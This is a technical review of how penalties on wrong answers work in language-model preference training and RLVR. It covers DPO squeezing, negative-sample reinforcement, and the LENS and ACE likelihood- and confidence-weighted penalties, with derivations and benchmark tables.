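Ren tested this in a toy model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. Training on random sequences as positive examples flattened the model's predictions. Adding equally long random sequences as negative examples made the predictions more concentrated.

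The experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, and 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response during training. Under DPO, the likelihood of preferred, rejected and even scrambled responses eventually fell. To find where the probability went, Ren took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer. The likelihood of the sequence formed by these tokens kept rising, as the theory predicts.

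If unlikely rejected answers cause the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren did this by including the rejected answers in the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This supports the explanation, although the extra fine-tuning also gave the model more varied text to learn from.

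Two other papers on preference training find the same source for the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeeze to updates against rejected answers. These updates grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which proposes a cooling-weighted form of DPO, finds the squeeze where the rejected answer is already easy to reject.

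### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

RLVR penalises answers that the model has just sampled, so most of them are fairly likely. Ren's account therefore predicts less squeezing than in DPO on a fixed dataset. Unlikely tokens still turn up in long rollouts, though, and each has a strong effect. In the three-answer example, one sample of B lowers B's score by 0.9, while one sample of A lowers A's by only 0.4. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that low-probability tokens produce disproportionately large gradients, which point in nearly the same direction as the full update. (Large gradients can also come from the other end: according to *Rewards as Labels* (2026), wrong rollouts that have become more likely since they were sampled can dominate GRPO's update.)

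In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling from the model makes squeezing self-reinforcing. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of the others. Later penalties on wrong answers don't restore it, because the probability they free goes mainly to answers that are already likely. Once a correct solution is too rare to appear among the samples, training can't reward it.

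When their remedy penalises a token in a wrong rollout, it also raises the probability of the tokens that the reference model ranked in its top eight at that point, excluding the penalised one. On five mathematics benchmarks, this brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average Pass@1 of 50.7%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. When training didn't raise those other tokens, the average was 48.9%. So where the freed probability goes seems to matter, but only by a couple of points. The method was also oddly sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and changing it by about 5% in either direction removed most of the gain.

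*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes GRPO's limited exploration to squeezing. After GRPO training on 10,000 questions, average Pass@128 over five competition benchmarks fell from 40.0% to 37.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but rose from 34.7% to 47.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. If squeezing occurred in the larger model, other effects of training outweighed it.

SPS interrupts GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates some of its own rollouts, particularly unlikely ones. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average Pass@128 to 51.3% but lowered its average single-sample accuracy from 8.6% to 7.3%. One question changes a benchmark's score by 3.3 points, so the Pass@128 gain amounts to about six questions out of 150.

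The most direct test of squeezing in that study is weak. Huo and colleagues measured the log-probability of greedy answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, the average was −124.3 for the base model, −122.4 after GRPO and −124.3 after SPS, which fits their account. On the 2025 problems, the paper reports the same value to seven decimal places for GRPO, SPS and a third method, which looks like an error. The paper's derivation also has a problem, because it changes only the penalised answer's score. That would raise the probabilities of all the other answers by the same factor, yet the paper concludes that nearly all of them fall.

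Ren's thesis describes a different harm from penalties in GRPO. Wrong rollouts often contain correct steps, and a uniform penalty on the whole rollout also makes those steps less likely in right rollouts. Ren sampled eight rollouts for each of 40 competition problems from the MATH dataset and applied one large update. For most questions, right rollouts gained more probability when the update ignored the wrong ones. One wrong answer about prime numbers below 30 listed the primes correctly, and the analysis marked tokens in such correct steps as harmful to penalise.

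### Questions the model almost never gets right

The effects of single steps can mislead, because training averages over many samples. Suppose the rollouts come from the current model and every wrong one gets a penalty of 1. Since p · ∇ log p = ∇p, the average update is

−Σ p_w · ∇ log p_w = −∇ Σ p_w = ∇p_right

where the sums run over the wrong answers w, and p_right is the total probability of all right answers. The last step holds because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one. On average, lowering all the wrong answers together is the same as raising the right ones. A small enough average step therefore can't make the right answer less likely, whatever squeezing occurs in individual steps.

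The same identity shows why uniform penalties do so little on very hard questions. The average update equals p_right · ∇ log p_right, which shrinks towards zero as the right answer becomes rarer. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.399 and the right answer has 0.001. The average update changes their scores by −0.0006, −0.0004 and +0.001, so almost nothing happens. A particular batch of wrong rollouts can still produce a sizeable update if each counts as −1, but over many batches these updates nearly cancel. (GRPO learns nothing from all-wrong groups anyway.)

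A likelihood weight breaks this cancellation. Let the weight equal the raw likelihood, and let the algorithm treat it as a constant when differentiating, which programmers call detaching it. The average update is then

−Σ p_w · p_w · ∇ log p_w = −½ ∇ Σ p_w²

This is minus half the gradient of the sum of squared wrong-answer probabilities. For a fixed total probability of being wrong, that sum is smallest when all the wrong answers are equally likely. The weighted penalty therefore makes wrong answers less likely overall and spreads probability among them.

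On the very hard question, the weighted update mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to the other. One average step of size 1 lowers A from 0.600 to 0.577 and raises B from 0.399 to 0.422, while the right answer rises from 0.00100 to 0.00101. That is a relative gain of about 1% for the right answer, compared with 0.15% under the uniform penalty. Once A and B are equally likely, the weighted update almost vanishes too.

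With thousands of possible answers, breaking up a dominant error could still be worthwhile, because the model would try more alternatives and might find one that the verifier rewards. The weighted penalty has a drawback on easier questions. In the original example, with C at 0.3 and small average steps, B receives about 2% of the probability lost by A under a uniform penalty and about 13% under the weighted one.

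All of this assumes on-policy sampling, where each rollout comes from the current model. With a fixed dataset, or rollouts from an older version of the model, an unlikely error can appear far more often than the current model would produce it. A likelihood weight would then compensate for the mismatch instead of counting likelihood twice, so it has a clearer purpose in DPO than in RLVR. The exact result about squares also holds only when the weight is the raw likelihood, and LENS and ACE use other weights.

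### Training on wrong answers only

If lowering the probability of wrong answers has the same effect as raising that of right ones, a model should be able to learn from its mistakes alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests this by splitting RLVR into two parts. Positive sample reinforcement rewards right rollouts with +1 and ignores wrong ones, while negative sample reinforcement gives wrong rollouts −1 and ignores right ones. The negative part is a uniform scheme because every wrong rollout gets the same penalty.

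They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows Pass@1 and Pass@256 percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AMC23 is another American mathematics competition, and PPO is the older algorithm that uses a second network as its baseline.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
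|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong rollouts alone gave nearly all of GRPO's improvement at k = 1 and matched or beat the base model's score at k = 256. Training on right rollouts alone did about as well at k = 1 but did worse at k = 256. The MATH results are more reliable than the competition results at k = 256, which rest on very few problems. On AIME, which has 30 problems, wrong-only training leads GRPO by one.

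Zhu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's mode for reasoning at length before answering, then tested whether training could recover the model's ability. Training on wrong rollouts raised Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model scores with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%. Training on right rollouts made the model worse on MATH and AMC23.

#### Why the two halves behave differently

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax gradient. Rewarding a correct token raises its score and lowers the scores of all alternatives, including other good ones. Penalising a wrong token raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, which favours tokens the model already rated as plausible. If the penalised token is nearly certain, such as routine grammar in a wrong solution, its score barely moves, because the change is proportional to 1 − p,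 where p is the token's probability. The model also receives no further penalties for a mistake it has stopped making.

Wang, Li and colleagues treat this same gradient as the cause of collapse. The three-answer example shows how they and Zhu and colleagues can both be right. Penalising a likely answer raises the probability of all the plausible alternatives, while penalising an unlikely one shifts probability from the rest to the top answer. Samples from the current model contain more of the likely errors, which favours Zhu and colleagues' reading, at least at first.

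The gradient analysis differentiates the token's probability, which multiplies every change by that probability and so acts as a likelihood weight. But the loss used in training divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which cancels this factor. The experiments therefore tested a uniform penalty, and their success is not evidence for a weighted one.

The identity above implies that the two halves have exactly the same average gradient, so the difference between them must come from something the average leaves out. It may come from the small number of samples, since a reward raises the probability of the particular right rollout that was sampled, while a penalty doesn't favour any particular alternative. It may also come from the limits the algorithm puts on each update, or from its reuse of rollouts after the model has changed. The experiments don't show how much each of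 these contributes.

#### Weighted-REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Zhu and colleagues' variant, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the reward of −1 for wrong rollouts but reduces the reward for right ones from +1 to +0.1. On MATH, it tied with PPO for the best Pass@1 and had the best or joint-best Pass@k up to k = 64. On AIME 2025, its Pass@k was best or joint best at every k above 1.

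Weighted-REINFORCE weights rollouts only by whether they are right, so all wrong rollouts still count equally. In the exact average, the parts of the update from right and wrong rollouts point the same way, so shrinking the reward for right ones would amount to a smaller learning rate. Its benefits must therefore have the same unexplained source as the difference between the two parts in practice. The small positive reward does seem to make training more stable. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on wrong rollouts alone, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE.

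Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, whose strong mathematical knowledge may make it unusually safe to fall back on existing alternatives. When Wang, Li and colleagues repeated wrong-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a different set of problems, its advantage was smaller. Average Pass@1 over five benchmarks was 48.6% for wrong-only training and 48.7% for GRPO. With 16 or 256 samples per question, depending on the benchmark, the averages were 77.4% for wrong-only training and 76.6% for GRPO.

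#### Penalties alongside rewards

Penalties may act differently in ordinary training, where rewards act at the same time, than they do alone. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects with a method they call endpoint probing. They took the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether the penalty part of each update made those answers more or less likely.

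In a test of a method for making Llama models forget selected information, penalties were the only training signal, and they pushed the models steadily towards the final answers. This fits Zhu and colleagues' claim that penalties alone can guide a model. In DPO, penalties did not clearly push the model towards the final answers on prompts like those in training. On related but different prompts, they pushed it away from those answers early in training and towards them later.

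In PPO and GRPO, the rewards pushed the model towards the final answers throughout, while the penalties pushed it away and nearly cancelled the rewards' effect. The researchers suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring instead of steering it to particular alternatives. This is plausible, but the measurement can't confirm it, since a push away from the final answers may lead to better or worse ones.

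The opposition is also hard to reconcile with the exact average, in which penalties and rewards push the same way on each question. PPO's rewards in this study came from a model that gives graded scores instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the identity doesn't apply to PPO. In GRPO, small groups of rollouts may be part of the explanation. Right and wrong rollouts share much of their wording, and in a small sample the rewards make that wording more likely while the penalties make it less likely.

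The researchers then varied the strength of all penalties together, for example by weakening them periodically or by strengthening them as more groups contained only right answers. With three training runs per setting, the adjusted versions scored higher on average than standard PPO and GRPO on every task tested, including mathematics and tool use. Changing the overall strength of a uniform penalty can therefore improve training by itself, so a fair test of likelihood weighting has to compare it with a uniform penalty of the same average size.

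## A penalty derived from maximum likelihood: LENS

Feng and colleagues were trying to reduce the computing time that GRPO wastes on negative groups when they derived a likelihood-weighted penalty from maximum likelihood estimation. The more likely the model was to give a wrong answer, the larger the penalty. They called the method LENS, for Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples. The algorithm they used for training differs from the derivation in several ways, and it rewards some wrong answers in negative groups.

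### From marks to a weight

Take a multiple-choice question with six options, A to F, of which A and B are right. A model that always answers correctly and has no preference between the two gives each of them a probability of ½ and the other options 0. Doubling these numbers gives each option's probability of being right, which is 1 for A and B and 0 for the rest. In general, for an ideal model π* of this kind,

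P(y is right) = π*(y | x) / D(x), where D(x) = 1 / (number of right answers to x)

Feng and colleagues describe D as the difficulty of the question. D is 1 when there is a single right answer and shrinks as the number of right answers grows. This is an odd measure of difficulty, since "What is 2 + 2?" has the same D as a hard competition problem with one numerical answer.

They then apply the same relation to the model in training, and treat π(y | x)/D(x) as its estimate of the probability that y is right. This equates how often a model gives an answer with how sure it is of the answer, which is an assumption. It allows the verifier's marks to serve as data for testing the estimates. The log-likelihood of a mark r is

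ℓ = r · log(π/D) + (1 − r) · log(1 − π/D)

This quantity, also called the log score, is high when the model estimates a high probability of being correct for right answers and a low one for wrong answers.

Maximum likelihood estimation changes the model's parameters to raise ℓ, so the next step is to differentiate. D depends only on the question, so a right answer contributes ∇ log π. A wrong answer contributes −∇π/(D − π). Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the two cases combine into

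∇ℓ = [ r − (1 − r) · π/(D − π) ] · ∇ log π

For right answers, this is the ordinary policy gradient with a reward of 1. For wrong answers, the reward is −π/(D − π) instead of the usual 0, so the penalty grows with π, the model's likelihood of the answer. When D = 1, a wrong answer with a likelihood of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.25, and one with a likelihood of 0.6 gets 1.5. The wrong-answer term is then the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − π), which Welleck and colleagues used to train models away from unwanted tokens.

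The formula works only if π is smaller than D. The derivation does not guarantee this, and the formula fails when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer. In the six-option question, D is ½. If the model gives the wrong option C a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 4. If it gives C a probability of 0.6, the estimated probability that C is right becomes 1.2, which is impossible, and the penalty becomes a reward of 6.

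Long reasoning makes the problem worse because y is then a whole rollout, and correct solutions can take countless forms. A rollout of 200 tokens, each with likelihood 0.95, has a sequence likelihood of only 0.000035, but even that exceeds D if the question has more than about 29,000 correct solutions.

### The objective behind the weight

When the rollouts come from the current model, Feng and colleagues prove that this gradient is also the gradient of a modified measure of accuracy. For one question, it is

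J = Σ_right π(y | x) − Σ_wrong π(y | x) · w(z), with z = π(y | x)/D(x) and w(z) = (1/z) · log(1/(1 − z)) − 1

The first sum is the model's accuracy. The second charges it for each wrong answer, at a rate w that rises with likelihood.

| z = π/D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(z), the charge in the objective | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| z/(1 − z), the weight in the update | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |

The weight in the update is larger because making an error less likely reduces both how often it occurs and the penalty for each occurrence. A wrong answer's total penalty is π · w(z), or D · z · w(z). The product z · w(z) equals −log(1 − z) − z, so its slope is 1/(1 − z) − 1 = z/(1 − z).

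Because the first sum is ordinary accuracy, the likelihood-weighted penalty is added to the uniform one. For small z, w(z) is close to z/2, so the second sum is roughly Σ π²/(2D). Apart from the factor 1/D, this is half the sum of the squared wrong-answer probabilities, which is what a penalty proportional to raw likelihood minimises. The LENS weight rises much faster at higher likelihoods. On the very hard question from earlier, with wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.399 and the right answer at 0.001, one average step of size 1 with D = 1 moves the wrong answers to about 0.501 and 0.498, while the right answer rises only to 0.00102.

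A model that is always right maximises J, however it divides its probability among the right answers. But J can be higher for the less accurate of two imperfect models. Suppose D = 1 and a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 70% of the time. Its J is −0.20. A model that is right only 25% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over 15 wrong answers, has a J of 0.23. Scoring the second model higher makes sense during training if variety helps the model find right answers later, but it makes less sense for a finished model that people ask once.

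Feng and colleagues also argue that the average gradient of the log-likelihood is zero at the ideal model. Their proof cancels a factor of 1 − P(y is right), which is zero when an answer is certainly right. The proof is therefore better suited to tasks where correctness is a matter of probability than to mathematics.

### From the derivation to the algorithm

LENS keeps GRPO's loss and changes only the rewards and, in negative groups, how the algorithm turns them into advantages. In a group of G rollouts, rollout i gets the reward

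r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − (1 − rᵢ) · (1/G) · π̄ᵢ / (D − π̄ᵢ)

where π̄ᵢ is its normalised likelihood under the model that generated it. The reward is a fixed number, so training does not differentiate through it. GRPO needs the token probabilities anyway, so the extra computation is negligible.

#### Normalised likelihood

The derivation uses the sequence likelihood π. If the penalty used it too, differences in length would typically give one rollout in a group nearly all the penalty and the rest almost none. Replacing π with π̄ avoids this, but π̄/D is no longer an estimate of the probability of being right.

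#### A floor under D

The number of right solutions to a question is unknown, but the average over a group of rollouts estimates it if each right rollout counts as 1/π and each wrong one as 0. A right solution with probability π makes up a fraction π of samples on average and counts as 1/π each time, so it adds 1 to the expected average. The reciprocal of the group average estimates D.

LENS sets D to the larger of this estimate and a floor, which is twice the highest normalised likelihood in the group. A negative group has no right rollouts to estimate from, so D is the floor. The floor will usually be larger in mixed groups too, if the estimate uses raw sequence likelihoods, as the paper's formula does. For example, if a group of 16 has one right rollout of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, the estimate is about 0.0006 and the floor is at least 1.9.

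The floor prevents the breakdown on confident errors by keeping the denominator positive and π̄/(D − π̄) at or below 1. It can also make D too large to be one over a number of right answers, which never exceeds 1. If the highest normalised likelihood is 0.9, for example, D is 1.8. The floor also keeps π̄/D at or below ½, so the steep part of the curve, where the weight reaches 9, is never used.

The floor also makes the penalty independent of the model's absolute confidence. Let u be a rollout's normalised likelihood divided by the highest in its group. When the floor sets D, the penalty before the factor 1/G is u/(2 − u). Halving every likelihood in the group doesn't change u, so it doesn't change any penalty. LENS penalises a wrong rollout more heavily the likelier it is relative to the others in its group.

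#### The factor 1/G

In a mixed group, GRPO always gives right rollouts positive advantages and wrong ones negative advantages. Weighted penalties could give a wrong rollout a positive advantage. Suppose a group of 16 has one right rollout with reward 1, one wrong rollout with reward 0 and fourteen with reward −1. The mean is −0.81, so the wrong rollout with reward 0 would get a positive advantage. Dividing the penalties by the group size, 16, raises the mean to 0.008, which makes that rollout's advantage negative. This division always keeps the mean of a mixed group above zero, because the penalties then add up to less than 1, the reward for a single right rollout.

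This factor, which does not come from the likelihood, makes the weighting gentle. For example, a group of four might have one right rollout and three wrong ones. The wrong ones have normalised likelihoods of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the right one's is below 0.90. GRPO gives each wrong rollout an advantage of −0.58, while LENS gives them −0.62, −0.58 and −0.53 respectively.

#### Negative groups

LENS normalises rewards in mixed groups as GRPO usually does. For negative groups, it subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It then multiplies these groups' contribution to the objective by 0.25, because differences in likelihood are a weaker signal than a verifier's mark. This factor is the method's only new tuning parameter, and Feng and colleagues used the same value for both of their models. Neither the factor nor the separate treatment of negative groups comes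 from the derivation.

### The length-preference argument

Feng and colleagues justify the normalised likelihood by changing the ideal model. The original gives every right solution the same probability, but a developer may prefer some to others, so the new one gives each right solution a probability proportional to a preference function ρ. The estimated probability that a solution is right becomes π/(D · ρ), where D is now one over the sum of ρ across the right solutions.

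Now let ρ = γ^T, where T is the number of tokens and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This favours short solutions. With γ = 0.95, a solution that is ten tokens shorter than another should be about 1.7 times as likely. The penalty for a wrong rollout becomes

π/(D · γ^T − π) = 1 / [ (D^(1/T) · γ/π̄)^T − 1 ] ≈ (1/T) · π̄/(γ − π̄)

The approximation treats D^(1/T) as 1 for long rollouts, and (1 + ε)^T − 1 as T · ε when T · ε is small. The result has the same form as the LENS penalty, with γ in place of D. It also has a factor of 1/T that the LENS reward lacks, although GRPO's loss already averages over each rollout's tokens.

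The argument explains the form of the penalty but not its size. For a rollout of 200 tokens, the approximation holds only if γ exceeds π̄ by well under half a percent. LENS replaces γ with at least twice the highest π̄. If γ were twice π̄ and D^(1/T) were 1, the exact penalty would be 1/(2²⁰⁰ − 1), which is effectively zero, whereas the approximation gives 1/200. A value of 1.8 is also outside the range that defines γ. The practical weight is therefore better understood as a heuristic inspired by the derivation.

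Another choice of ρ leads to a uniform penalty. Feng and colleagues show that if ρ is the current model's own likelihood, the weight becomes 1/(D − 1) for every wrong answer, and D is one over the model's success rate on the question. At a success rate of 25%, D is 4 and every wrong answer gets a penalty of ⅓. (D can exceed 1 here because the preferences can add up to less than 1.)

Whether maximum likelihood favours heavier penalties for confident errors therefore depends on which ideal model one assumes. The original derivation assumes one that gives equal probability to every correct solution, including extremely long-winded ones. Setting ρ to the model's own likelihood makes the ideal the current model with its wrong answers removed, which seems at least as reasonable and yields a uniform penalty.

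### A negative group, step by step

Suppose the model gives four wrong answers to a question, with normalised likelihoods of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80. D is twice the highest, or 1.8.

| Normalised likelihood | π̄/(D − π̄) | Reward after dividing by 4 | After centring | After the factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.000 | −0.250 | −0.022 | −0.005 |
| 0.88 | 0.957 | −0.239 | −0.011 | −0.003 |
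| 0.85 | 0.895 | −0.224 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | −0.200 | +0.028 | +0.007 |

Before centring, all four rewards are negative, as the derivation requires. Subtracting their mean of −0.228 makes the last two positive, so training raises the likelihood of two wrong answers. The least likely answer receives the largest adjustment in the group, which reinforces it.

Mishra and colleagues prove that centred advantages in a group sum to zero. This is harmless in a mixed group, because the correct rollouts receive the positive advantages. In a negative group every rollout is wrong, so some wrong rollouts must receive positive advantages unless all the rewards are equal.

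Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the average is taken over right and wrong rollouts together. Averaged over wrong rollouts alone, ∇ log π points in a direction that makes wrong answers more likely overall. Subtracting the negative mean of their rewards therefore adds a push toward wrong answers, which offsets the general push against them that the uncentred rewards would have given. On average, the remaining update moves probability from likelier wrong rollouts to less likely ones.

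### When the reinforcement matters

Moving probability between wrong answers can still make the right one more likely. In a softmax model with one score per answer, an update whose advantages add up to zero leaves the score of every unsampled answer unchanged. An unsampled right answer then gains probability if the wrong answers whose scores fell had more probability before the update than those whose scores rose.

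In the three-answer example, wrong answers A and B have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, and right answer C has 0.30. If an update lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1, C's probability rises to 0.315, but B's also rises, to 0.116. Centring has an advantage here because it avoids the squeezing effect.

If the update instead lowers the score of B, the rare answer, and raises the score of A, the common one, C falls to 0.285. This can happen in LENS if the model reaches A through many varied lines of reasoning, each with a modest likelihood per token, and reaches B through one fluent argument.

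Centring also removes the penalty when a model writes the same wrong answer word for word in every rollout, because the likelihoods and rewards are then all equal and the centred rewards are zero. This mainly affects short answers, since long reasoning rarely repeats exactly. But a likelihood-weighted penalty seems designed for confident errors, and the most repetitive of these can go unpenalised.

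The harm is limited because an unlikely rollout's reward falls as the rollout becomes more likely, so the reinforcement fades once the wrong rollouts have similar normalised likelihoods. The updates are also small. The largest in the worked group is 0.007, compared with the −0.58 that GRPO gives each wrong rollout when one in four is right. Feng and colleagues used groups of 16, which divides the rewards by a further four. It is therefore surprising that, in their ablation, much of the benefit of LENS appears to come from negative groups. They also report stable training for more than 1,000 steps, so the reinforcement did not visibly derail these runs.

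The effect matters most on questions that the model never solves. Every group is negative on these questions, so the model learns only from the differences in likelihood. When a question also has mixed groups, their correct rollouts provide a much stronger signal. A low normalised likelihood may come from an original approach or from garbled text, and LENS rewards both.

Without centring, every reward would stay negative, but the rewards in the worked group would range only from −0.250 to −0.200, which is close to a uniform penalty. Penalties with nothing to balance them can also destabilise training. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, tried the fixed rewards of Weighted-REINFORCE and found that training could collapse. In the collapsed run, the number of fully solved questions dropped sharply and wrong answers surged. They found that training was less stable when the penalty was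 larger relative to the reward.

### Other ways to use negative groups

Several research groups tackled the same problem in 2025 without LENS's weighting, two of them by adjusting the baseline. Nan and colleagues add an imaginary right answer when computing a group's mean and standard deviation, which gives each rollout in a negative group of four an advantage of −0.5. They also limit updates against wrong answers more tightly to keep training stable. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the group mean with a running estimate of the model's success rate on the question, so it can penalise a wrong answer even when the model attempts the question only once.

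*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) measures how undecided the model was at each token by the entropy of its prediction. In a negative group, it penalises tokens more heavily where the entropy was low. It is the closest of these methods to LENS because it also puts the largest penalties where the model was most certain, but it works token by token and never rewards a wrong answer.

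Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, instead sample more rollouts for hard questions, because they think many negative groups result from bad luck. A model that solves a question in one attempt out of ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. On one set of training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.5% with a single attempt and 81.3% with 256. More sampling would therefore produce a right answer to reward for many negative groups, and training would not have to rely on differences between wrong answers.

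## A penalty based on growth in confidence: ACE

ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty) bases its penalty on how much likelier training has made a wrong answer, whereas LENS uses the answer's likelihood under the current model. Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning accidentally makes some wrong lines of reasoning so probable that the model rarely produces any others.

Training can make a wrong answer more likely even though the verifier never rewards one. A wrong rollout can share its opening steps with rollouts that end correctly, and rewarding those rollouts makes the shared steps more likely. The squeezing effect can also make a wrong answer more likely, because penalising a rare error can move probability to a more common one.

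### From a shift to a multiplier

Xu and colleagues use the confidence shift, c = log(π/π_ref), to sort wrong rollouts into three classes. An overconfident error has a positive shift, so training has made it more likely. An exploratory error has a shift near zero. A self-correcting error has a negative shift, so training is already removing it. Xu and colleagues sometimes merge the last two classes and call every error with a shift of zero or less exploratory.

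ACE leaves the advantages of right rollouts alone and multiplies those of wrong ones:

A_ACE = A · (1 + α · softplus(c)), where softplus(c) = log(1 + e^c)

The constant α sets the strength of the weighting and is 1 by default. Since e^c is the ratio of the two likelihoods, the default multiplier is 1 + log(1 + π/π_ref). The table shows this multiplier applied to a group of four rollouts with one right, where GRPO gives each wrong rollout an advantage of −0.58.

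| Shift c | Current likelihood ÷ reference likelihood | softplus(c) | Multiplier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.13 | 3.13 | −1.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | −0.98 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.61 |

Under ACE, an error whose likelihood hasn't changed gets a 69% larger penalty than under GRPO, and only errors that have become much rarer keep roughly their GRPO penalty. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that ACE leaves exploratory errors untouched. If the reference model is the model at the start of training, every shift is zero at the first step, so ACE at that step is exactly GRPO with all penalties multiplied by 1.69.

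A simpler function, ReLU, would avoid this. It equals c when c is positive and 0 otherwise, so it adds nothing for exploratory errors. Xu and colleagues prefer softplus because it separates borderline errors more finely and because ReLU has a kink at zero that could destabilise training. The second reason seems mistaken, because ACE treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, so it would never differentiate ReLU.

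### Errors on which ACE and LENS disagree

The earlier pair of errors, one with a steady likelihood of 0.90 and the other up from 0.30 to 0.60, shows how differently the two methods can weight the same errors. The first could be a misconception that training has not changed, and the second could be a bad habit that the model picked up during training. The LENS weights below leave out the division by group size and assume that both errors are in one group, where the highest likelihood is 0.90.

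| Wrong answer | Reference likelihood | Current likelihood | LENS weight | ACE multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old misconception | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| New bad habit | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

LENS penalises the misconception twice as heavily as the habit, while ACE penalises the habit about a quarter more.

ACE can't penalise the misconception much more than this. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so an answer that starts at 0.90 can have a shift of at most 0.11 and a multiplier of at most 1.75. An answer that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a multiplier of 3.40, even though the model still gives it only once in a hundred attempts. "Overconfident" is a slightly misleading name for errors with a positive shift, because the shift measures growth in confidence rather than confidence itself. Heavy penalties on answers this rare also cause squeezing.

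In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured the same log-ratio for individual tokens in real models, comparing each token's probability before and after RLVR. The tokens with the largest relative increases still had comparatively low probabilities after training.

#### Why most sampled errors will have a positive shift

There is another problem with treating every positive shift as a sign of trouble. Averaged over the current model's own rollouts, the confidence shift equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

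KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence is never negative, so the average shift is positive once the model has changed. This happens because a model mostly samples outputs that training has made likelier. The average covers right and wrong rollouts together, but much of their gain in likelihood can come from wording they share.

For example, suppose training raises the probability of a stock opening phrase from 5% to nearly 100%. This adds log 20, or about 3, to the shift of every rollout that begins with the phrase. If the shift were not divided by length, a wrong rollout with this opening would get a multiplier of about 4 even if the probability of its reasoning had not changed.

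Such changes are realistic. The same team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. On average, the predictions differed most near the start of a response, and the difference rose somewhat again near the end, where the model formats its answer and ends the response. So a positive shift can come from a change of format as well as from a mistake that training has reinforced.

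### ACE as a selective divergence penalty

Many reinforcement learning set-ups penalise the model's KL divergence from its starting point, to stop it drifting too far. This penalty holds back right and wrong answers alike. Xu and colleagues prove that ACE approximates a more selective penalty, which mainly holds back wrong answers that have gained probability.

For one question, their selective penalty is

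R = |A| · Σ_wrong π(y | x) · softplus(c(y))

where |A| is the size of GRPO's penalty for a wrong rollout. Each term in the KL divergence has the form π · c. When c is large and positive, softplus(c) is almost equal to c, so a wrong answer that has gained a lot of probability contributes to R about what it contributes to the divergence. When c is very negative, softplus(c) is close to zero and the answer contributes almost nothing.

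The resemblance ends near c = 0. If the current model is identical to the reference model, the KL divergence is zero, but R is 0.69 · |A| times the probability of being wrong. The selective penalty is therefore mostly a plain penalty on wrong answers near c = 0.

#### The omitted term

Training against R itself would require differentiating both factors, π and softplus(c), because c also depends on the current model. The product rule gives

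∇[ π · softplus(c) ] = softplus(c) · ∇π + σ(c) · ∇π, where σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^−c)

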